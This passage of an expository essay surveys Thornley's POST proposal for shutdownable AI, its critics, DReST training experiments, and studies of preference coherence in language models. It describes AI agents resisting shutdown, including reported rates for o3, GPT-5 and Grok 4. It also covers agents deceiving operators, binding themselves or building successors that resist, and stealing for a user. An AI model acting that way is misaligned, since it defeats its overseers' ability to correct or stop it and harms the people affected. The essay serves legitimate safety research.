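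The sacrifice can be large. Suppose the fact-finding AI would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it shuts down tomorrow or runs for another day without discovering anything. It will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice, but patience also helps make it useful.

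A gap between L and S blocks step 2, but it must be wide enough that the AI doesn't prefer L⁺ to S either. If a large enough improvement to L could make the AI prefer it to S, as with the egg and the album, the AI would resist shutdown once it had enough to gain.

Designers could instead violate the third condition of the First Theorem by training the agent to dislike tampering with the button. But an agent can interfere with the button by hiding its behavior, misleading its operators, making threats, setting up a decoy button or getting another agent to block the real one. Thornley worries that training against each method would produce a list of separate aversions, and that the agent would find a method not on the list. Even a general aversion might be too weak if the agent had an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

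### Gaps that no improvement closes

The version of *The shutdown problem* that includes Thornley's solution, the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, recommends training agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths, where length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley (2025) renamed the proposal and derived it more fully in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is a history. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of same-length histories, but none between histories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. For example, if such an agent wants only paperclips, it will prefer ten to nine when both histories end on Tuesday, but it won't prefer a history with a billion paperclips that ends on Wednesday to one with a single paperclip that ends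 on Tuesday.

Real agents choose between lotteries, so Thornley has to get from POST to choices under uncertainty. He does this in three steps.

1. He calls two lotteries *same-length* if they give some probability to exactly the same lengths. POST, together with Lederman's Negative Dominance and two other conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy, implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.
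2. He adds a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). If an agent has no preference between several results, it won't pay to make some of them more likely and others less likely. He concludes that the agent never pays to change the probabilities of different lengths. He calls this *Neutrality*.
3. If resisting shutdown always costs something, a neutral agent likes some way of allowing shutdown better than any way of resisting. So it doesn't resist, provided that it never chooses an option it likes less than another available one.

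Here is an example. Action X leaves the button alone, and action Y pays 0.5 to reverse the odds of an early shutdown.

| Action | Short history | Long history | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Worth 1, probability 0.9 | Worth 10, probability 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Y | Worth 0.5, probability 0.1 | Worth 9.5, probability 0.9 | 8.6 |

An expected utility maximizer chooses Y because it values a long history much more than a short one. A neutral agent compares short histories only with short ones and long histories only with long ones. X is better by 0.5 in both comparisons, so the neutral agent chooses X and lets people shut it down.

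Thornley defends ILPACS with the example of an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to decide which flavor a customer gets. A customer with no preference among the flavors won't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel. He also expects training to make AIs behave this way. If a user doesn't mind which of two identical cups of coffee a robot brings, the robot shouldn't spend the user's money bribing the barista to hand over the one on the right.

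ILPACS requires more than having gaps in preferences and avoiding dominated strategies. An agent that applied the Caprice Rule to expected utilities could choose either X or Y, because a utility function that values long histories far above short ones favors Y, and one that does the reverse favors X. Commenting as EJT, Thornley says that agents following the rule can refuse to give anything up for such shifts, but ILPACS requires them to refuse every time. Petersen's results about chance events don't automatically cover neutral agents, because his agents prefer X to Y only if no utility function rates Y higher.

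### How such an agent could be useful

Neutrality alone leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent's task is to put money in its user's account. It can add $1 today, or invest and add $3 tomorrow if it's still running, and there is a 1% chance of shutdown before then. Investing gives $0 instead of $1 if shutdown comes early, and $3 instead of $1 if it doesn't. Neither option is better in both cases, so Neutrality doesn't determine which the agent should choose.

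Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. For each length *l*, a utility function *uₗ* represents the agent's preferences among histories of that length, and *Xₗ* is the lottery that X gives if the history has that length. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ *uₗ*(*Xₗ*) > Σ *uₗ*(*Yₗ*).

An ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out. In the example with the button, X scores 1 + 10 = 11 and Y scores 0.5 + 9.5 = 10. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

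The derivation requires a way to compare amounts across lengths. Designers can supply one by training the agent to be indifferent to certain trades, such as a dollar less in a long history for a dollar more in an equally likely short one. Thornley calls this the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The investment example then works as follows, with each pair giving the dollars in a short history and in a long one:

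1. By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to an even chance of a short or long history with results (0, 2.5).
2. By the yardstick, it is indifferent between that and the same even chance with results (1.25, 1.25).
3. By Neutrality, it prefers (1.25, 1.25) to (1, 1).
4. By Transitivity, it prefers (0, 3) to (1, 1), so it invests.

Designers can make the agent act as if early shutdown had any fixed probability they like by choosing a different yardstick. The agent then behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when shutdown happens. It doesn't need false beliefs to behave this way, because it can know exactly how to block the button and still see no reason to give anything up to do so.

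### Independence instead of Completeness

Thornley argues that an agent with preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths need not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because a competent agent gives every possible length a nonzero probability. If it gave a length zero probability, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept ruinous bets against that length. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore same-length lotteries, which Neutrality+ can rank.

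If every choice the agent faces after training is between same-length lotteries, its preferences among its actual options are complete. The gaps that training leaves in its preferences matter because they lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths later. The agent still isn't an expected utility maximizer, but now because it violates Independence rather than Completeness.

Thornley gives an example in which a neutral agent comes to prefer an option it had planned not to choose. Lottery X gives an 80% chance of a short history worth 1 and a 20% chance of a long one worth 6. Lottery Y gives a 20% chance of a short history worth 1 and an 80% chance of a long one worth 5. A neutral agent prefers X, since the short histories are equally good and the long one is better in X. Now suppose a coin toss comes first, where heads leads to the choice between X and Y, and tails gives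 a long history worth 1. Before the toss, a long history is worth about 1.8 on average if the agent plans to choose X, and about 2.8 if it plans to choose Y. The agent therefore prefers the plan to choose Y, but if the coin lands heads, it will prefer X.

The 2015 paper called this kind of problem *managing the news*. If Y involves resisting shutdown, the agent has a reason to bind itself before the toss, perhaps by building a robot that will resist on its behalf if the coin lands heads. Thornley replies that building the robot takes resources, and that the way that takes the fewest would probably be easy for people to notice. In the example, the agent won't bind itself if it would lose more than about 0.47 at each length by doing so. That is reassuring when the stakes are this small, but if the agent could gain millions, the loss from building a robot would be small by comparison.

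The same problem affects whether the agent will keep its gaps. Thornley had conceded that gaps alone may give it no reason to resist completing its preferences. Neutrality helps, because an agent that became an expected utility maximizer would choose Y in the button example, and the neutral agent prefers X to Y. But money pumps for Independence might still give the agent a reason to change its preferences. Thornley acknowledges this in a footnote but answers that doing so would be difficult, would use resources and would probably be noticed. So the coherence argument is still relevant to his agent, even if the money pumps for Completeness fail.

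Wentworth accepts part of the case for gaps. His post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an AI that should follow one goal while the button is unpressed and another once someone presses it. In the comments, Thornley agreed that this behavior implies incomplete revealed preferences, and said he had made a similar point with his Second Theorem. On trammelling, Wentworth worried that an agent following Petersen's rule might still give up resources to cause or prevent a press. Neutrality forbids this directly, but the coin toss shows that an agent able to bind itself can still get around Neutrality.

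### When resistance isn't a pure cost

Neutrality keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting would leave it worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is true in almost every situation, since the agent could have spent the same resources on its goals instead of on resisting. One exception is an AI that builds a paperclip factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. The AI would have left the button alone if it had been elsewhere, so having several separate ways to shut the AI down should be enough protection.

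A harder exception arises when an agent can learn something about itself by surviving an attempt at resistance. Suppose that allowing shutdown gives the paperclip AI 1 paperclip in a short history and 3 in a long one. Resisting gives it none in a short history but 10 in a long one, because an AI that has resisted and is still running has evidence that it's powerful. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, and Neutrality+ favors resisting by 10 to 4 if both lengths count equally.

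Thornley argues that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. A neutral agent would therefore make the feeblest attempt it could, which would probably fail. In his example, the attempt raises the chance of a long history only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects an agent to learn more from people allowing it to continue than from overcoming them, since it will be less sure about their attitude than about its own abilities. Both arguments rest on guesses about what agents will believe. The first also assumes that low-effort attempts are ineffective, which may be false for a digital agent that can copy itself to another server in seconds.

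A reader of the 2025 paper asked about people who get in the AI's way without shutting it down. If someone is standing where the AI would build a paperclip factory, it might send a drone to remove them, and might hide the drone so that nobody stops it. The AI would be indifferent to shutdown but would still have a reason to deceive people. Thornley replied that secrecy helps only if people who noticed the drone would fight the drone but leave the AI running. He thinks they would probably shut the AI down.

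Neutrality about when it is shut down removes one of an AI's motives for deception, the wish to avoid shutdown, but leaves the others in place. A bank can block a suspicious transfer and a rival company can sue, though neither can shut the AI down. The AI could therefore gain by deceiving them even if the deception doesn't change when it is shut down, and hiding something from outsiders may also hide it from the AI's operators.

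### Successors

An agent that doesn't resist shutdown might build another agent that does. Thornley considers this a real concern but points out that the easiest way for an AI to get help is to copy itself, and the copies will also be neutral. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would have to set up a training process and then get the new agent to do what it wants. The original agent also won't make sacrifices to hide what it's doing from people who might shut it down.

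This answer is weaker for an AI whose job is to train other AIs, since it already has a training process. An agent could also delegate work to an existing system that someone else trained to have preferences without gaps. In both cases, the agent might end up with a helper that resists shutdown without having made a special effort to get one.

A commenter on *The shutdown problem* raised a more general objection to Thornley's claim that the agent would act openly. A neutral agent fully considers what happens if nobody shuts it down, however unlikely that is. It may build a successor in plain view because it has no reason to hide if people never intervene. The commenter argued that if designers can make an AI care about such unlikely cases, they have simpler ways to make it safe. For example, they could train it to predict what people would have wanted it to do in the unlikely event that humanity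 had agreed not to build AI before solving the alignment problem. But that would require the AI to learn a complicated fact about human wishes, whereas Thornley argues for POST on the grounds that POST is simple enough to train.

Some researchers want an agent that does more than allow shutdown. The 2015 paper uses *corrigible* for an agent that also lets people modify it, repairs its safety measures when they break, and keeps doing these things as it changes itself and creates new agents. Max Harms, whom Thornley cites on this subject, made corrigibility the goal in his 2024 series "Corrigibility as Singular Target". POST falls well short of that standard. If the shutdown button breaks, a neutral agent has no reason to use any resources to fix it unless its other goals give it one.

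### What the safety costs

A neutral agent can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. It has a 99% chance of staying on and adding another $100 if it works legally, but only a 1% chance if it steals. Working legally therefore earns $100 on average, while stealing yields $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late.

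Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. They would need to get POST right on the first attempt, but could then correct the agent's other goals over several rounds. This would work for a theft of $2, but would be less comforting if the agent did something irreversible before anyone noticed.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this lost performance is a high "safety tax". He compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they'll be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. That person ignores how paying affects their chance of going to jail. In Thorstad's example, an agent moves around a grid collecting coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects more coins, but a POST-trained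 agent presses it only some of the time. The loss grows without limit as the later coins become more valuable.

Thornley had anticipated the comparison. The tax dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas a POST agent has no corresponding preference between a long history and a short one. So the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But its user may well prefer the long history, and Thorstad is right that the user bears the loss.

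The drawback is smaller than it might seem, because the length of an agent's history depends only on when it receives a shutdown signal. Being hit by a car isn't a shutdown signal, so it doesn't shorten a trash-collecting robot's history. If the robot crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of being worth 4 or 0 by the time of shutdown, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it's worth 3, so a neutral robot waits. The user can also keep a useful agent running by not pressing the button, though the agent won't try to avoid giving people reasons to press it.

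Thorstad also doubts that designers need to accept this tax to prevent a catastrophe. He objects that the First Theorem describes agents that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down could convince an AI that continuing would be harmful. If the AI cares about human wishes at all, it also won't be indifferent to tampering with the button after such a request. Thornley points out that AI may not always do what people want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't either, but that it isn't a threat to his life.

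Thorstad's argument gives some reason to expect AI to comply with shutdown, while Thornley wants protection in case it doesn't. He presents POST as a third line of defense, behind training AI to do what people want and training it to dislike resisting shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also argues for incomplete preferences, but its analysis of shutdown doesn't rely on them. Using a single utility function, it models shutdown as a game in which a machine assists a person, and looks for conditions under which blocking a shutdown instruction is always a dominated choice.

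Experiments so far partly support both worries. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved math problems after a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated resistance in the three models they tested.

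*ShutdownMod* (2026), which lists Thornley as a contact, inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and lets the agent check that a request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. Some agents that didn't comply said they were putting their task first. This failure differs from the one in Thornley's theorems, which assume that pressing the button shuts the agent down. An agent could have no preference about when the signal comes and still ignore it, so designers also have to train it to obey.

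## Does training produce complete preferences?

POST and the other proposals for keeping gaps in an AI's preferences are useful only if training can produce gaps and doesn't later close them. If no theorem requires Completeness, an AI's preferences depend on what its developers reward, how it learns and what data it learns from. Since 2024, researchers have trained small agents and language models to have gaps, while others have measured how well the choices of ordinary language models fit a utility function.

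### Simplicity and selection

One of Thornley's commenters argued that expected utility maximizers are a simple, natural kind of agent, so people who select for capability will probably get something close to one. For example, 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and a utility function determines the preference within every pair using only 500 numbers. An agent whose preferential gaps followed no pattern would need extra information about each pair to know whether it had a gap there. If training favors simple ways of earning reward, it should favor the utility function.

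One reply is that complete preferences are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, but this is weak evidence about what training produces. There are about 102 million ways to rank ten pizza toppings, counting ties, and about 9 trillion transitive preference relations on them, so fewer than one in 80,000 is complete. An agent whose preferences were picked at random from these would almost certainly have gaps. But training doesn't pick at random, and most of the 9 trillion relations are too messy for a system to learn easily.

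A better reply is that gaps can be simple too. Describing an agent with two utility functions and a gap wherever they disagree takes 1,000 numbers for the 500 outcomes. POST requires only a separate ranking for each trajectory length and a rule against comparing trajectories of different lengths. Simplicity is therefore a strong argument against scattered, arbitrary gaps but only a weak one against gaps with a clear pattern.

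The choice of reward probably matters more than either argument. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually gives each result a score. If one result scores 2 and another scores 3, an agent that sometimes picks the first loses reward, so it learns to pick the second every time. Some methods, such as standard value-based ones, can't learn to choose at random because they estimate how much each action is worth and take the best one.

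This gives developers a reason to expect complete preferences over whatever they score, and that reason does not depend on the exploitation that Bales discussed under Avoidance. It also applies to a developer who closes gaps in an agent's preferences to get better average results across many situations. But developers choose the scores, and they can reward an agent for varying its choices.

### How to recognize a gap

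An agent that chooses the album over the egg once may prefer the album, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap between the two. To tell these apart, an observer has to make three different offers and repeat each one. An economist who assumes Completeness would conclude from the single choice that the agent likes the album at least as much as the egg. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out, the standard theory of revealed preference makes this assumption, so it excludes options the agent can't compare.

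Let A be the egg, A+ the egg plus a dollar, and B the album.

| Offer | If the agent is indifferent between A and B | If it has a gap that a dollar doesn't close |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Its choice varies | Its choice varies |
| A+ or A | It always takes A+ | It always takes A+ |
| A+ or B | It always takes A+ | Its choice varies |

The second offer matters because an agent that doesn't care about dollars would also vary its choice on the third.

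*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a language model choosing between two options has some probability of picking each, so researchers need a standard for how strongly it must favor one before they call that a preference. On Thornley's definition, an agent that takes option X 60% of the time has no preference. Read strictly, the definition also implies that an agent that takes X 99% of the time has no preference, although most people would say it prefers X and occasionally makes a mistake.

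Noise can also look like a gap. Suppose an agent has a complete ranking but finds albums hard to value, so its estimate of B changes from one choice to the next. It may then vary between A+ and B while always taking A+ over A. An observer can check for this by offering the agent a choice between the album and the album plus a dollar. If the agent makes a fresh, noisy estimate of each album, it will sometimes take the plain album, which an agent with a gap won't do.

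This check doesn't work if the noise affects both albums together, for example because the agent is sometimes in the mood for albums and sometimes for eggs. But such an agent behaves as if it had two utility functions and picked one at random before each choice, which is one way of having a gap in its preferences.

### Rewarding an agent for variety

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward to produce preferential gaps between histories of different lengths. Their agents move around small grids and collect coins. In the main example, a round lasts four steps, or eight if the agent walks over a button that delays shutdown. The best coin the agent can collect is worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one.

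An agent that simply earns the value of its coins learns to press the button nearly every time. The new scheme, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), has the agent play the same grid many times in a row. In round *i*, a coin worth *c* earns

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *N* is the number of earlier rounds that had the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a round of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and was 0.9 in the experiments. If an agent has just played ten long rounds, another long one multiplies its reward by about 0.59, while a short one would multiply it by about 1.69.

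The agent can't observe or remember its earlier rounds, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and his coauthors prove that, over a series of at least two rounds, any policy that maximizes expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible in the time it has.

They score agents on two measures. *Usefulness* is the value of the coins an agent collects, as a fraction of the most it could have collected in a round of the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of length,

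−Σ *pₗ* log₂ *pₗ*,

where *pₗ* is the probability of length *l*. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. An agent that chooses one length 89% of the time scores about 0.5.

After 131,072 rounds, DReST agents averaged 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness. Agents with the ordinary reward averaged 0.20 on neutrality and 0.94 on usefulness. The usefulness score doesn't count the coins an agent misses by ending a round early, a loss that Thorstad calls a safety tax.

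The gap depends on dividing by *m*, which gives the best short round and the best long round the same basic reward, so the agent never learns that one is worth more. Another experiment left out the division and offered a coin worth 1 at one length and a coin worth anywhere from 0.01 to 100 at the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. The paper concludes that a rough estimate of *m* is good enough. But an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 can choose one length nearly nine times in ten, so it could strongly favor the more valuable coin and still count as having no preference.

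DReST agents' choices across different grids together match the pattern in the table. The agents reliably choose a long round with a coin worth 2 over a long round with a coin worth 1. When the alternative to either of these is a short round with a coin worth 1, they sometimes choose the long round and sometimes the short one. But each grid had its own agents, so no single agent made all three choices. The researchers expected that one agent trained on several grids would show the same pattern.

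A DReST agent also maximizes its expected reward over a whole series of rounds, so whether its preferences are complete again depends on what we take them to be about. Its ranking of series is complete, but it has preferential gaps between the results of single rounds.

### Larger agents and language models

An agent trained on a single grid might memorize what to do there. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Both numbers include rotated and reflected copies, but no version of a test grid appeared in training.

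*Towards shutdownable agents*, in results updated in October 2026, reports that DReST agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on the test grids, while agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 0. DReST agents also scored higher for usefulness, with 0.74 under both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary-reward agents. The researchers hadn't expected this gain in usefulness, and suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from fitting its training grids too closely.

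They also trained four language models on 2,048 written choices. In one, a model has to analyze a dataset and can choose when it will be shut down. It can deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3 if it is shut down after 50,000 steps, or one that scores 9 or 7 if it is shut down after 100,000. DReST rewards the model for choosing the 5 and the 9 about equally often and avoiding the 3 and the 7. The test used 500 prompts about kinds of tasks that hadn't appeared in training.

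In the table, the first number in each cell is for models trained with the ordinary reward, and the second is for models trained with DReST.

| Model | Neutrality | Pays to delay shutdown | Pays when there is little to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03, 0.80 | 87%, 68% | 71%, 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02, 0.76 | 98%, 93% | 91%, 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06, 0.65 | 86%, 66% | 76%, 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04, 0.88 | 94%, 75% | 93%, 71% |

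The researchers estimated neutrality from eight answers to each prompt, so even a model that chose each option with equal probability would average only about 0.90. Usefulness was at least 0.99 for every trained model. The models kept choosing at random even though the longer history often offered a much better score. This is good evidence of a gap in their preferences, because an indifferent agent would have chosen the longer history for even a small improvement. But the neutrality score is an average over prompts, so it can't show whether a model chose the longer history more often as that history's advantage grew.

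In April 2026 the team reported a neutrality of 0.96 for a language model in an earlier version of the experiment, but they later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of their results. A model that always picks the first option listed will seem to choose at random if the order keeps changing. For the new version, they randomized the order, had the models reason before answering, and checked that the answers still varied when the order stayed the same.

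The last two columns of the table test Neutrality in Thornley's sense, which means never giving anything up to change the odds of different shutdown times. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of early shutdown, where its work will score 3, and a 35% chance of later shutdown, where it will score 9. It can lower the chance of early shutdown to 25% by giving up two points whether shutdown is early or late. This raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse because its work would be worse in both cases.

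DReST made all four models more often refuse to pay, although their training included only choices without chance. This somewhat supports Thornley's prediction that training for POST will also lead to Neutrality. But on the main test, all four models still paid in at least about two thirds of cases. They also paid less often when they had less to gain, whereas a neutral agent would refuse however much it stood to gain. The training seems to have weakened the models' preferences about when they are shut down without removing them.

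A general increase in randomness doesn't explain the change. In a control where influencing shutdown improved the work at one or both lengths and made it worse at neither, DReST models still influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time. And where there was little to gain, two of the models influenced it less than half the time, which wouldn't have happened if training had only pushed their choices toward fifty-fifty.

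### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues studied 23 language models that hadn't had any training of this kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot." They repeatedly showed a model two of these, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

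They then looked for utilities that fit the answers. Their statistical model represents the utility of each outcome *x* by a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)]),

where Φ converts a difference into a probability. It gives 50% if the means are equal and approaches 100% as *x* pulls ahead. If the fitted utilities correctly predict choices that the researchers had set aside, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

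The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. The value these models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its results. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

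The rate of circular choices is evidence about gaps in the models' preferences. If a model prefers A+ to A but tosses a coin to choose between B and either of them, it will choose in a circle a quarter of the time, by taking A over B and B over A+. If fewer than 1% of the sets produce a circle, at most about 4% of them can be like this. So the largest models can't have had many gaps of this kind among these outcomes.

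The paper's direct measure of Completeness is less informative. It averages a model's confidence in its choices and counts greater decisiveness as a sign of more complete preferences. But under the paper's own definition, an indifferent agent has complete preferences too. A model that reliably chose one option from every pair would have no gaps in its preferences, but an average doesn't show what happens in the pairs where a model remains undecided. To look for a gap in those pairs, a researcher would have to improve one of the options.

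### What forced answers leave out

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) criticizes *Utility Engineering* for giving models no way to say that they couldn't compare two outcomes. The paper compared models' answers with and without a neutral option, and the answers produced a ranking of countries when the scale forced models to take a side. It concludes that such answers are largely a product of how researchers ask. Adding a neutral option would show where a model is reluctant to choose, but not whether it is indifferent or unable to compare the outcomes.

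*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests Completeness by asking each question twice, with the options in a different order the second time. It counts a violation if the model's choice changes with the order or if the model calls the options "undecidable" or "incomparable." Calling them that at least resembles a gap in the model's preferences. But a choice that changes with the order may just reflect a habit of picking whichever option comes first, which an agent with complete preferences could also have when it is indifferent.

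Language models also tend to fill in gaps when they reason about someone else's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of preferences to a model and asks about two options that those preferences don't rank. In one task, the two models tested almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide," although they correctly answered similar questions that the preferences did settle. This suggests that a definite answer from a language model is poor evidence of an underlying preference, though it doesn't show what the models themselves prefer.

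In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items, and how much money would make the person indifferent to exchanging one item for another. That amount should equal the difference between what the person would pay for each item. Shah's payments had to meet a similar condition to yield a utility function. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function, which could mean that the models represented the person as having incomplete preferences, or just that the answers were inconsistent.

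A ranking that fits a model's choices well may still not reveal a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure with seven models and predicted 94% of the choices they had set aside. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers just urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time. So a language model can have a nearly complete ranking of outcomes without working harder for the ones it ranks highly.

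The ranking may also depend more on the situation than on the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's preferences among countries change with its deployment context.

### Do more capable models behave more consistently?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) came closer to the test for a gap by improving and worsening one side of a comparison. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making seven versions including the original. They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

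When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97% of the time on average. But they passed only about 60% of the comparisons with other statements, and the best result was 80%. When a model failed, it might choose A over B but B over A+, even though it preferred A+ to A when comparing them directly.

Ajayi and colleagues call this incoherence, but an agent with a gap could do the same, and the study's results are consistent with both explanations. An agent that tossed a fair coin for every comparison with B would pass less than 1% of the time, because seven sets of 20 tosses almost never come out in rising order. The test would therefore count a perfect gap as extreme incoherence. But a model that always picked the first option listed would pass every time, because it would choose each rung exactly half the time.

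The researchers also ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always or nearly always gives its most likely answer. A model that was evenly split between two options could therefore appear to prefer one. The models usually made the same choice in nearly all 20 trials, so the reversals weren't random. Small differences in wording may have caused them by settling each comparison separately.

The results don't support the claim that consistency simply grows with capability. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one passed most often, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning helped all three:

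| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites another 2026 study with a similar pattern, which found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but substantially fewer in models that used more reasoning. It also cites a 2025 finding that larger models largely satisfy the axioms. These results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. A model can rank a fixed list of outcomes almost perfectly and still become inconsistent when the items on the list change.

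Reasoning doesn't always help. GLM-4.5, which can run with or without reasoning, passed 80% of the comparisons without it and 71% with it. Even when reasoning does help, the model may not have found a preference it already had. A model that can't compare two things might reason its way to the same tie-breaking rule each time, which would also make its choices more consistent.
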